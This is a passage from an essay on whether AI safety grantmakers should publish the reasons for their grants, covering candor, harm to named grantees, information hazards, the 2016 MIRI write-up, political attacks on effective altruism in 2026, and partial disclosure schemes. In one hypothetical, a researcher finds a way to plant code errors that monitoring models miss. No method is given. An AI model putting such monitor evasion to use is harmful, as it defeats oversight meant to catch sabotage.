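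It is also unclear how much of the discipline depends on a public audience. The BMJ's 2010 reviewers already had to sign reports that the authors would read, and the prospect of strangers reading them too didn't noticeably improve their work. If grantmakers behave similarly, a fund could get much of the benefit by asking a well-informed colleague to argue against each memo before the vote. That would catch sloppy reasoning but help less against a bias the colleague shares.

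## Harm to grantees and declined applicants

Suppose Dana Ortiz's grantmaker resists all these pressures and publishes exactly what she thinks, including that Ortiz gives up too quickly when an experiment fails. Ortiz still gets her $90,000, but she will be applying for jobs and grants for years, and anyone who searches for her name may find that criticism.

### One opinion in a small field

In a large field, other opinions would soon dilute a harsh public judgment. A young biologist has journal referees, a department and several possible funders, so a reader can weigh one low rating against the rest. If nine people rate her work 7 out of 10 and one rates it 3, the average is 6.6. An applicant in a small field might have only two ratings, and if those are 7 and 3, the average is 5. If the grantmaker's rating is the only public one, readers see only the 3.

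A leading funder's opinion also influences other funders. A smaller fund might read the page and turn Ortiz down because of it, and an employer who hears of both decisions might think that two funders had assessed her independently. Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants in 2025 totaled more than ten times those of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so readers may well assume that its staff investigated more thoroughly than they could themselves. For the same reasons, a favorable write-up helps a grantee more when it comes from a leading funder.

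### What Open Philanthropy published about MIRI

The best-documented case is a 2016 grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had been writing about AI risk since the early 2000s. Few people felt able to judge its mathematical research. Open Philanthropy wrote at length about the grant because its staff expected donors to want a frank assessment.

MIRI submitted five of its best recent papers and results to Open Philanthropy. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed them, though not everyone read everything. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

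Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its main line of research had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other work Open Philanthropy might fund. It compared MIRI's total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. It also said MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some mainstream AI researchers dismiss the problem, or avoid it for fear of association with MIRI. It mentioned unprofessional behavior by MIRI's staff but gave no examples, and a small staff can't easily answer such a charge.

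Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 anyway. Its staff were unsure of their assessment, partly because Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI. They also gave MIRI credit for its early work on making AI systems' goals match human values. They thought they could defend any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that would "most accurately signal" their attitude. So even a database entry with no rationale would have conveyed a judgment to anyone who knew how much MIRI needed.

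The page gave the conclusions about the research but not the detailed argument for them, which staff planned to publish later. Donors could read anonymous reviews of three of the papers but couldn't see how staff had weighed those reviews.

MIRI's staff saw the page before it went up. When it announced the grant, MIRI (2016) linked to the page, told supporters that the money wasn't a full endorsement, and described the reviews as generally negative. It considered the criticisms reasonable but thought some of the disagreements would take a longer conversation to settle. It argued that two papers the reviewers thought unimportant had led directly to a stronger result called logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, and it published those predictions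 with its replies.

### Whether the page hurt MIRI

MIRI's annual fundraiser opened later that month. According to MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), 247 donors gave $589,316 in six weeks, about $160,000 short of the target. MIRI had just replaced its summer and winter fundraisers with a single one in the fall, and its best guess was that many donors were waiting for the end of the year. Donors closed the gap by 22 December.

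MIRI had expected between $1.6 million and $2 million from other donors in 2016, however, and had probably received about $1.4 million by late December. Some donors may have decided not to give after reading the page. Others may have decided that MIRI no longer needed them after a large grant, which could have happened even if Open Philanthropy had published only the amount. With the $500,000, MIRI had about $1.9 million, within the range it had expected without Open Philanthropy's help. That winter, MIRI also referred donors to favorable evaluations by several people, including Dewey and Nick Beckstead, who had led the investigation.

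Open Philanthropy's support then grew quickly. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* describes a renewal of $3.75 million over three years. Staff were still skeptical, but an outstanding machine learning researcher had written them a very positive review of logical induction. They were also less worried about sending an exaggerated signal, because they had made several more grants in the field by then. This supports the point about small fields, since the funder itself thought each grant was a weaker signal about a group once there were more grants to compare.

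Open Philanthropy then gave MIRI $2,652,500 over two years in 2019 and $7,703,750 over two years in 2020. With money left from 2019, its support came to about 60% of MIRI's predicted budget, according to MIRI (2020). MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explained that Open Philanthropy usually preferred not to provide more than half of an organization's funding. The share may have been high because the published doubts had put other funders off, or just because Open Philanthropy's giving had outgrown theirs.

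The 2016 page also stayed relevant, perhaps longer than intended. In Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, staff wrote that their view of the basic pros and cons had changed little since earlier write-ups, and they repeated this in 2020. So a reader who wanted the reasons for the largest grant had to go back to an assessment of papers that were four or five years old.

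Publishing candid reservations did not end the funder's relationship with MIRI, and any loss of other donors was modest at first. But MIRI had a staff, a website and hundreds of loyal donors, and the criticism came with a $500,000 grant. Ortiz could perhaps post a reply, but few people would read it.

### What the protections cost

In 2014, according to Karnofsky, GiveWell was drafting a formal procedure for negotiating write-ups with grantees in advance, based on an agreement with the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large American foundation. Agreeing on text early spares the grantee a surprise, but it can delay the funding. Agreement is also easiest before anything has gone wrong. If Ortiz's project fails, the funder may want to publish things neither side discussed, and if it has promised her a veto, donors may never learn about the failure.

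Review by the grantee takes weeks or months and protects some people better than others. An organization with other funders can argue over a sentence, while Ortiz, who hopes for a second year of money, might accept one she thinks is unfair. Open Philanthropy saved time when it left this step to the grant investigator's discretion, but the grantee's protection then depended on a busy person's judgment. It also sometimes delayed a page until the grantee had set up a website or issued a press release, which makes little difference to readers.

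The right to withdraw protects an organization from a damning review, but it distorts the public record. If a funder reviews ten charities and the three with the most negative draft reviews withdraw, readers of the other seven reviews will think too well of the whole group. Readers who know about the rule may also assume the worst about a charity that withdrew only because its staff were busy. GiveWell's version was generous, since organizations could even ask it not to disclose that they had taken part.

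Anonymous grants let readers see what a fund paid for without learning who got the money. Between May 2023 and March 2024, 25 grantees of the Long-Term Future Fund, who received $790,251 in total, asked for anonymity in the fund's public reports. Readers can't check anonymous grants for conflicts of interest, and other funders can't find the grantees. Anonymity is also hard to achieve in a small field, where a university, a topic and a year may identify someone. Open Philanthropy removed individuals' names from some of its old pages as well as new ones, but anyone who had saved a copy of an old page still had the names.

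EA Funds gave grantees the most complete protection in November 2021, when it made public reports optional. According to *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 Grant Recommendations*, 52 of the fund's 327 grantees in the 16 months to April 2023, about one in six, asked for no report. Together they received $1.41 million. Their choice isn't surprising, since commenters had ridiculed some grantees in the 2019 thread.

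Optional reporting leaves donors with less information, and some of them complained in the comments on *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*. One was skeptical of grants for personal mental health support and wanted to know whether the fund made them, but recognized that others might give more if they knew it did. This donor suggested publishing totals by type of grant, without names. A manager liked the idea but wanted grantees to be able to opt out of even broad categories. The fund's successor now promises totals by cause area, which would meet part of the request.

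The new head of EA Funds later replied that it referred private grants to private funders so that public donors didn't pay for projects they couldn't see. He added that the funds were mostly for people happy to rely on the managers' judgment. Another reader pointed out that Giving What We Can was recommending such funds to "most people," who can't assess the managers. The April 2023 report mentions only two referrals to other funders, so a donor could reasonably ask how many of the 52 unreported grants used public donations.

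### What a published refusal tells a reader

These protections help grantees. The fund turned down Lee Park, so he has no grant to offset the criticism, and readers may conclude more from the rejection than it supports.

Suppose a quarter of a fund's applicants are strong. The fund is good but far from perfect, and it declines half of the strong applicants and 90% of the weak ones. Of 100 applicants, 25 are strong and 75 are weak. The fund declines 12.5 of the strong ones and 67.5 of the weak ones, on average, or 80 in all. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a declined applicant is strong is

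(0.25 × 0.5) ÷ (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.9) = 0.125 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 16%

So a reader who knew nothing else about Park should lower the probability that he is strong from 25% to about 16% after learning that he was declined. An award is much more informative. It would raise the probability to about 63%, because 12.5 of the 20 successful applicants are strong.

A reader who trusts the fund too much might believe it declines only 10% of strong applicants. She would then put the chance that Park is strong at 0.025 ÷ 0.7, or about 4%. If she runs another fund and interviews anyone with at least a 10% chance of being strong, she won't interview Park, though she would have if she had judged the first fund correctly.

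Her decision can then mislead others. If she refuses Park only because of the published refusal, her refusal adds no information, and the right estimate is still 16%. But someone who mistakes the two refusals for independent assessments of equal accuracy will estimate about 9%, and about 5% after a third copied refusal. Readers could avoid this mistake if they could see that the later funders had only followed the first, but a form letter or a list of declined applicants wouldn't show that.

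The example is fairly realistic about how common refusals are. Someone at EA Funds estimated that the Long-Term Future Fund received about 911 applications in 2023 and funded 196, or 22%, although some applicants had withdrawn or applied for irrelevant projects. In the 16 months to April 2023, it had accepted 37%. The same person said the fund had raised its standards, mostly because it had less money, so some people it refused in 2023 would have got grants a year earlier. An employer who comes across one of those refusals in 2026 is unlikely to know that the standards had changed.

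Publishing the reasons for a rejection could raise or lower a reader's opinion of the applicant. Park's fund declined him because his plan repeated earlier experiments, a criticism of the plan that should barely affect what anyone thinks of him. But that kind of reason may be unusual. In *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022), Linch, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote that when he seriously considered a project and then rejected it, the reason was usually the applicant or the fit between applicant and project. If he is right, a fund that published all its real reasons would mostly be publishing doubts about named people.

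### Rumor, and feedback in private

Withholding rationales can also harm applicants. Linch often heard that the fund didn't support some subject or country, when usually it just hadn't found a suitable applicant there. People who believe these rumors don't apply, and some of them may be suitable. A commenter on *Grantmakers should give more feedback* reported that paid AI safety researchers regularly complained over lunch that nobody understood Open Philanthropy's funding policy. Funders can also pass on their doubts privately, and applicants who never hear those doubts can't respond to them as MIRI could when doubts about it were published.

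Rejections without reasons also frustrate applicants. In *Hamp's Shortform*, Hamp described getting a standard rejection from EA Funds with a link asking for feedback on the fund. Some applicants want reasons badly enough to publish the letters they receive, as Jason Green-Lowe did for the Center for AI Policy. Form letters are also common outside AI safety, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Grant Proposal Rejected?* (2016).

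Private feedback seems to prevent most of this harm. Park learns that the fund wants new experiments without the public finding out that it rejected him, and he can decide whether to show the reason to his next funder. But funders often don't give private feedback, partly because it takes time. About 700 of the Long-Term Future Fund's applications in 2023 didn't lead to a grant, and half an hour of feedback on each would have taken 350 hours.

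Linch mainly objected that feedback rarely changes the outcome. He thought a grantmaker would need careful attention and several calls to improve someone's plans, and even then would seldom turn a rejected applicant into an excellent one. Quick remarks could do harm, since people may give too much weight to comments from a funder. Commenters on the feedback post added that most of the criticism would be harsh and fundamental. Naming one fixable problem could also give false hope, because an applicant with five problems might spend a month on that one without learning about the others.

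The founder of an effective altruism group in Romania, who wrote that post, pointed out that these objections apply mainly to detailed feedback. They don't justify giving applicants nothing by default and one sentence on request. Linch also judges feedback mostly by whether it gets the fund a better application. Park might use it to choose another funder, or to give up and take a job, and either could help him even if he never applied to the fund again.

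Green-Lowe's letters also suggest that a funder can't count on private feedback staying private. A grantmaker who expects an applicant to post her email may leave out the personal doubt that mattered most, so private feedback can lose candor just as a public rationale can.

Some kinds of feedback avoid most of these problems. *David Kristoffersson's Quick takes* suggested that AI safety funders who can't answer applicants individually share statistics instead. One commenter proposed giving each application a rating, with a public guide on what to do next. Another remembered the Survival and Flourishing Fund telling him that his application wasn't near the top of those it had rejected, so he wouldn't get detailed comments. The fund ranked its applications anyway, so this took almost no extra work. He gave up the project in that form and still thinks he was right to.

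## Information hazards and political exposure

A published refusal hurts Lee Park mainly because readers conclude too much from it. Some rationales would do harm even if every reader understood them correctly, because they would give accurate information to people who could use it to do harm.

### Technical, strategic and personal hazards

Suppose Dana Ortiz's pilot study found a way to plant errors in code that every monitoring model misses. A rationale that described the method to explain why her project was urgent would also help anyone who wanted to sabotage code. Even mentioning only that an unpublished method had worked surprisingly well could do some harm, because other people would know where to look, and a richer lab might finish the work before Ortiz did. Her grantmaker can usually avoid this technical hazard by leaving out the method, since the doubts about Ortiz's schedule and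 experience don't depend on it. But the grantmaker can't leave it out when the method is the whole case for the grant.

Strategic hazards come up mostly in policy work. For example, a funder might pay a group to win support for a safety testing bill and explain on its website that the group will approach two undecided legislators in March. Opposing lobbyists could then visit those legislators in February. This kind of information soon stops being sensitive, so the funder could publish the same page in April, whereas a sabotage technique may stay dangerous for years.

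The remaining hazard is legal or personal. If a grantee's government punishes contact with foreign organizations, being named in a grants database could put the grantee in danger, whatever the rationale says. The funder can publish its reasons without the name, provided the details don't identify the grantee.

Funders don't publish counts of the grants they keep private because of information hazards. The best evidence concerns the 52 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund left out of its April 2023 report at the grantees' request. In the comments on that report, a manager said that some applicants wanted privacy because of information hazards, and that at least one fund should be willing to support them. But the manager said these cases were "very much in the minority" of anonymous applications and grants, and didn't want to use them as an excuse for secrecy. Even if they made up nearly half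 of the 52, that would be about 25 grants, or under 8% of all those the fund made in the period. If they made up a fifth, it would be about 3%.

Most of the 52 grants were for $30,000 or less. Another manager explained that people who asked for privacy mostly didn't want their connection with effective altruism, or with worries about human extinction, to become widely known. Requests for privacy were therefore usually about personal exposure and rarely about technical danger. But the fund mainly supported individuals, so its experience is a poor guide to strategic hazards, which are probably more common at funders that pay for advocacy.

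### The risks on Karnofsky's list

When Karnofsky explained in 2016 why Open Philanthropy would write less, he listed three risks of sharing too much in contested areas. Opponents who read about a grantee's plans could anticipate them. People who disliked Open Philanthropy's goals might harass it. And the public might misread its thinking, which could put off future staff and partners, along with the well-informed critics it relied on. He gave AI as an example of the last risk, since some people would think the funder alarmist and hostile to technology, while others would think it obsessed with technology. He thought Open Philanthropy had largely managed this, though its careful public statements had taken a lot of time.

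That list doesn't include technical hazards. Karnofsky also applied the same three risks to the basic facts of a grant. If publishing even the date, amount and recipient could reveal tactics, invite harassment or mislead people, staff would usually delay the database entry until they had worked out how to talk about the grant. He expected this to be rare. The policy is odd for someone who wants to publish less, because it assumes that a good explanation prevents misreading.

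Coefficient Giving's current exceptions to publishing grants in its database are narrower than before. They cover only grantees' safety, privacy and effectiveness, especially in "sensitive political or legal environments," and no longer list damage to its own reputation. They don't explain why the hundreds of published grants have no reasons attached, so information hazards can account for only a small part of the missing information.

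Leaving the reason for a grant off a funder's website doesn't always keep it secret. Coefficient Giving's *Privacy Policy* (2026) states that the organization may disclose applicants' information in response to a subpoena, a court order or a request from a government agency. The information it collects includes research proposals, budgets, progress reports and records of grant recommendations.

How much these risks count against public rationales depends on what opponents use. If names and amounts are enough, a funder with a public database already faces most of the risk. American foundations have to list their grants in tax filings anyway.

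### Politico and the congressional fellows

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022, with nearly $3 million set aside for the first group of fellows. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Critics feared that the fellows would focus Congress on speculative dangers and favor AI companies with ties to Open Philanthropy.

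Most of the story rested on names, amounts and relationships. It gave the size of grants to think tanks, including $5.5 million and $10 million to RAND, and drew on interviews and the fellows' biographies on Horizon's website. It also reported Karnofsky's ties to the Amodeis, which Open Philanthropy had itself disclosed on its 2017 page about the OpenAI grant. That detailed rationale did contain material useful to a critical reporter, but disclosing conflicts of interest is one of the best reasons to publish a rationale.

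Two other passages came from texts written for applicants. Open Philanthropy had told them that congressional fellows would research technology policy and educate members of Congress, and Politico added that the fellows would help draft legislation. A 2022 document invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks," but it also said that the program valued ideological diversity, and both organizations told Politico that they didn't screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. Fellowships have to advertise for applicants, so a rule against public rationales would not have kept either text out of the story.

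Several critics complained about secrecy. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from." Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought the influence was "all kind of hidden." Within days, Fortune (2023) called the influence covert. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, wouldn't say how much it had spent on the fellows since the first grant, and Horizon's director didn't answer when Politico asked what share of its money still came from Open Philanthropy.

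Levine said that Open Philanthropy had played no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows. It could have published that statement on a grant page a year earlier, when nobody would have taken it as a defense.

A franker page could also have made the story worse. If a grantmaker had written that she hoped the fellows would win support for licensing AI companies, Politico would surely have quoted her. Someone who believes licensing would prevent a disaster will count that as a loss. But the senators' offices would have learned something they needed to know about who was paying their staff.

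### Subpoenas for funders' names

Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, had criticized OpenAI's corporate restructuring and worked on SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblower protection at large AI companies. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in early August 2025. According to Calvin's account, reprinted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #15*, the company asked Encode about its funders and any contact with Elon Musk, whom OpenAI was fighting in court, and asked Calvin for all his private communications about the bill. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it.

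The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described the subpoenas as ordinary evidence-gathering for the Musk case, meant to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. The groups called it intimidation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, one of the groups, complained that insurers had turned the group down because of the news coverage, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. He added that the group had never taken Musk's money and would happily have told OpenAI so.

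These accounts contain no evidence that OpenAI relied on a funder's published reasons. It suspected that a rival was secretly paying its critics, and such a suspicion is easier to hold when little information is public. Fuller disclosure might still not have satisfied a company preparing for trial, since a list of donors can't prove that there are no others.

A subpoena can also demand unpublished memos and messages. The legal risk therefore comes largely from writing things down, and a funder could avoid it completely only by giving up the private memos that let colleagues check each other's judgment. Publication adds some risk, because a company can read a web page without going to court and use it to decide whom to subpoena. A funder that has backed a group in order to block a particular company's plans has good reason to let a lawyer read the rationale before publishing it, or to wait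 until the dispute is over.

### The attacks of 2026

Criticism of AI safety funding became much louder in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about AI and the company's chief executive called for slower development. Forlini (2026) reported in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that other officials attacked the movement as dangerous. *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026), published on Fox News's website, linked Coefficient Giving's money to the campaign for new AI rules.

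The longer investigations looked at personal connections and money. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* examined safety group leaders' former jobs, political donations, romantic relationships and EA Forum accounts. Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, argued that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, couldn't be independent of Anthropic because some of its support came from the philanthropy of Moskovitz, who had invested in the company. Bass called for a congressional investigation. Protos, which had not checked his claims, reported in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* that his post drew nearly five million views.

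Moskovitz and Tuna had tried to prevent this. In early 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest," as Tuna put it in Forbes India's *Change agents*. Her explanation didn't stop Bass, and a grant page probably wouldn't have either. But a grant page could have helped a reporter check the accusation, for example by stating who had decided on METR's grant and whether METR would keep the money after a harsh report on Anthropic.

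Old grants can also draw criticism. Earlier in the year, Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* highlighted criminal justice grants of a kind that Open Philanthropy had stopped making in 2021. The article listed recipients and amounts, such as $11.75 million to the Alliance for Safety and Justice, alongside statements from some grantees' websites. A critic accused the funder of giving "quietly," although it had listed most of its grants publicly for years.

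One attack did use published reasoning against effective altruism. In *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, DataRepublican cited research by the think tank Rethink Priorities on how much weight to give animals' welfare, and told readers that three chickens, or 32 shrimp, had the same "moral weight" as one human. DataRepublican acknowledged that the think tank had warned against treating these figures as absolute ratios, but still drew a broad conclusion about the movement. A White House memo also accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families," according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), though AFP did not trace the phrase to the research.

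This is the misreading Karnofsky feared, and careful caveats didn't prevent it. The source was a research project, but a grant rationale with similar numbers would be just as easy to quote. In AI safety, the passage most likely to be misused would be an estimate that a grant cuts the chance of human extinction by a few millionths, or a sentence about trillions of future people. Most of what a donor would want to know about Ortiz's grant doesn't involve either kind of claim.

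Congress's letters that year instead concerned the sources of funding for opposition to data centers, and hiding those sources was part of the alleged offense. In June Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate groups opposed to data centers for possible links to China, as reported in Fox News' *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*. On 22 September two House committee chairmen asked the Treasury and the tax authorities whether charities had served Chinese interests by funding that opposition and whether intermediaries had concealed the donors, according to RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026).

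An earlier letter, from December 2023, did concern AI safety grants. Members of the House science committee from both parties asked for more information, complaining that they could find nothing public about how the new US AI Safety Institute would choose outside researchers to fund, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Alarmed Over Lack of AI Grant Transparency* (2023). A government agency owes the public more than a private donor does, but the complaint in both cases was about secrecy.

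People who fund opposition to AI regulation also face criticism. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) describes criticism of Greg Brockman for a $25 million donation, made with his wife, to a political group that opposes restrictive AI rules. His critics needed to know only his name, the amount and the group's position.

These episodes are weaker evidence for publishing than they first appear, because funders had published few detailed reasons to quote. They show that names, amounts and personal ties are enough for a damaging story, but not that hundreds of frank rationales would have been harmless. The use of the animal welfare research suggests that opponents would have searched those rationales for material.

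### What silence did at Wytham Abbey

The argument over Wytham Abbey, where critics had the price of the conference venue but no reasons for buying it, shows the opposite danger.

A price alone is especially misleading for a building, because the owner can resell it. Suppose a hypothetical funder pays £10 million for a venue, spends £500,000 a year on upkeep and sells it after four years for £9 million. The venue has cost £3 million, plus whatever the £10 million could have earned or done elsewhere, minus the fees saved by not hiring other places. A short page with the real numbers would have let critics argue about how many conferences the movement needed and whether hotels would have been cheaper. With only the price, they were likely to compare the full sum with the mosquito nets it could have bought.

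None of the hazards described above applied. The purchase involved no dangerous technique, opponents had no obvious way to exploit the reasons for it, and nobody's safety depended on keeping them private. The forum commenter who brought up the case thought that releasing only the price had not made people more confident in the decision. He added that people involved seemed to admit in hindsight that they should have done more research or listened more to outside opinion. That is one reader's impression, and a paragraph of explanation might have given hostile readers more to attack, but withholding the reasons clearly did not prevent criticism.

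Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, drew a similar lesson from this autumn's attacks. He told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes," and that it could explain them better.

### Exceptions or a general policy

To decide whether to withhold a rationale, a grantmaker needs to know how much risk it would add to what the database entry already creates. Suppose the entry for a $500,000 advocacy grant creates a 10% chance of an attack that would cost the project $50,000, and a full rationale would raise that chance to 12%. The rationale would add $1,000 to the project's expected loss, so the funder should publish it if explaining the grant is worth even 1% of the grant's size, or $5,000. If the rationale would instead reveal what the group plans to do next and raise the chance to 40%, it would add $15,000,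 which outweighs that benefit.

Only a few kinds of grant resemble that second case, including research whose value lies in a dangerous method, campaigns and lawsuits still under way, and work by people whose government or employer might punish them. Funders can explain many of these grants later, or without naming the recipient. A public rationale for Ortiz's grant would need to omit only the trick that monitoring models fail to detect.

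The best argument for a general policy of silence is that withholding reasons only for sensitive grants reveals which grants are sensitive. If a funder makes 200 grants, ten of them sensitive, and explains all the others, anyone can identify the ten by their missing reasons. If it also leaves 30 ordinary grants unexplained, only one in four of the unexplained grants is sensitive, and with 90 it is one in ten. A funder therefore needs to leave some ordinary grants unexplained as cover, but most already leave plenty, because staff don't have time to write about every small grant. Cover also matters only when knowing that a grant is sensitive would help an opponent, and it seldom would when the grantee just wants to keep her name out of search results.

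Coefficient Giving had 226 public AI safety grants in 2025. If one in ten were sensitive, which is probably too high, explaining none of them would protect about 23 grants and leave about 203 unexplained for no security reason. Even if Coefficient Giving left 90 of those 203 unexplained so that a missing rationale wouldn't reveal a grant as sensitive, it could safely explain the other 113.

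## Partial forms of disclosure

Explaining those 113 grants at ten hours each would take Coefficient Giving's staff more than 1,100 hours. People who want fuller explanations have suggested several substitutes that would take less time or carry less risk. A funder could explain only some of its grants, publish later, publish forecasts instead of arguments, show its reasoning to a few outsiders, or leave the publishing to applicants or individual grantmakers.

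### Explaining a random sample

A funder that makes 200 grants a year would need 2,000 hours to write a rationale for each one, at ten hours per rationale. It could cut that to 200 hours by explaining only 20 grants, chosen by lottery.

The funder should hold the lottery after staff have made their decisions. A grantmaker who knew in advance that she would have to explain Dana Ortiz's grant might call an extra referee, or fund the well-known university lab instead. Outsiders would then judge all 200 decisions by the most careful ones. She should also publish the memo she wrote at the time, without the confidential details, because a new account might include reasons that occurred to her only later.

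A lottery should also weaken the pull toward safe choices. In the earlier example, dread of explaining Ortiz's grant took three points off her score of 12, so the lab won with 10. If the dread shrank in proportion to the chance of publication, it would take off only 0.3 points, and she would win with 11.7. Real fear doesn't shrink in exact proportion, but explaining a grant is less frightening when the explanation will probably never be published.

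Suppose specialists read the 20 rationales and think four of the decisions were bad. The best estimate is that 20% of the year's grants were bad, but with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be from 8% to 42%. Five years of similar results would narrow the range to 13–29%. Readers can therefore use a sample to identify a fund that often decides badly, but not to rank two fairly good funds.

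Publishing rationales for a random sample of grants can reveal common faults. If 20 of 200 grants went to friends of the grantmaker, a sample of 20 has an 89% chance of including at least one of them. The chance falls to 19% if only two did.

The sample reveals very little about any one grant. Ortiz's grant has a 90% chance of staying unexplained. If 16 of the 20 sampled decisions looked sound, a donor can guess that the decision to fund Ortiz has an 80% chance of being sound, but would guess the same about every other unexplained grant. Another funder deciding whether to pay for her second year still wouldn't know about her referees' doubts.

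Funders could give larger grants a better chance of being selected for explanation. Suppose ten of the 200 grants are for $1 million and the rest are for $40,000. In a plain lottery, there is about a one in three chance that none of the ten large grants is selected. Explaining all ten and ten random small ones would take the same 200 hours and cover 59% of the money. Staff would then know in advance which large grants they had to explain, though they probably give those more attention anyway. Giving each large grant a 70% chance instead would keep some uncertainty. Small grants need to stay in the lottery because favoritism, such as a grant to a friend, is easy to miss at that size.

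Staff will have to withhold some of the sampled rationales for the reasons in the previous section. If they quietly replace those grants with ones whose rationales are easier to publish, the sample is no longer random, so they should publish the number withheld instead.

AI safety funders that explain a minority of their grants, as the Long-Term Future Fund did in 2023, have usually chosen which ones to explain. If 40 of a fund's 200 grants are bad and staff explain the 20 they are proudest of, readers may not see a rationale for any of the 40 bad ones.

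### Publishing later

Delaying disclosure suits grants that are sensitive only for a while, such as the lobbying campaign in the previous section. It also lets a funder report the result alongside the original reasons, though GiveWell didn't do so on its ALIMA page.

Delaying a rationale doesn't save staff time, and writing it may take longer if the grantmaker has left or forgotten the details. A rationale published after a one-year grant ends also comes too late for anyone deciding whether to fund a second year.

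Delaying publication may not do much for candor either. Newer members of the Federal Reserve's committee became more cautious despite its five-year delay, although its transcripts identify each speaker, which may have added to their caution. A grantmaker with doubts about Ortiz has little reason to feel freer to express them if they will be published next year instead of next week.

Readers may also suspect that staff improved the memo after learning how the project turned out. To prevent this, the funder could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the memo on the day of the grant. This is a short code computed from the memo, and changing even one word would produce a different code. When the funder releases the memo, anyone can compute its code and check that it matches the published one.

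### Publishing the odds

Another proposal is for funders to publish each project's estimated probability of success. To avoid embarrassing anyone, they would base the published estimate on the plan, not the person, and release it only after the grant ended. Suppose Ortiz's grantmaker thinks a typical researcher would have a 70% chance of finishing the paper, but gives Ortiz 60% because she has never run a year-long project alone. The funder would publish the 70%.

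Publishing a grant's odds of success could help people whose ambitious projects fail. If the published odds were 20%, a future employer could see that the funder had expected failure. But the 70% published to protect Ortiz is a poor way to judge the grantmaker's forecasts. If the grantmaker privately put the odds at 60% and was exactly right, about 60 of 100 such grants would succeed, and the published figure would make her look too optimistic.

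A funder that published its real odds of success for each grant could be scored on them. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. If a grantmaker gives five projects an 80% chance each and five others 20%, and four of the first group and one of the second succeed, her score is 0.16. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25, so she can apparently tell better projects from worse ones, though ten forecasts are too few to be sure. If each forecast took 15 minutes to set and 15 to score, 200 grants would take 100 hours.

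GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) compares the organization's predictions with results. Staff reported that their 2020 grants to New Incentives, which pays caregivers in northern Nigeria small sums to have children vaccinated, were about twice as cost-effective as they had predicted. They also estimated that the share of children receiving a deworming drug had risen by 10 to 20 percentage points in places where a grantee worked, but they didn't know how much it would have risen anyway. An AI safety funder would have at least as much trouble telling what its grants changed, so it should forecast things like finished papers, not reductions in risk.

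Even near-term success can be hard to define. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, one team funded through the blog's grants program describes its plan for software to check the designs of drug trials. The team says it made its method millions of times more efficient and showed it to American and European regulators, then switched to AI safety research after GPT-4 came out. Someone scoring a forecast that regulators would adopt the software might call the project a failure. If a funder can define success precisely, it might do better to offer a prize for it.

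A funder also has to score every forecast. Longview Philanthropy's staff don't always make forecasts, and they check them only when they renew a grant, according to *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023). Disappointing projects are less likely to be renewed, so this practice probably misses many forecasts that were too optimistic.

### Reviewers bound to confidentiality

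After Grilo complained about Open Philanthropy's short write-ups, another forum user suggested that outside reviewers, such as researchers, forecasters, academics or nonprofit executives, read its internal analyses under nondisclosure agreements. They would see the referees' names and the doubts about Ortiz that a public page would leave out.

Suppose two reviewers each spend three hours per memo on 20 randomly chosen memos. That takes 120 hours of their time, or $12,000 at $100 an hour, and perhaps 20 hours of staff time to prepare files and answer questions. Grantmakers might still soften their memos for reviewers, but probably less than they would for the public.

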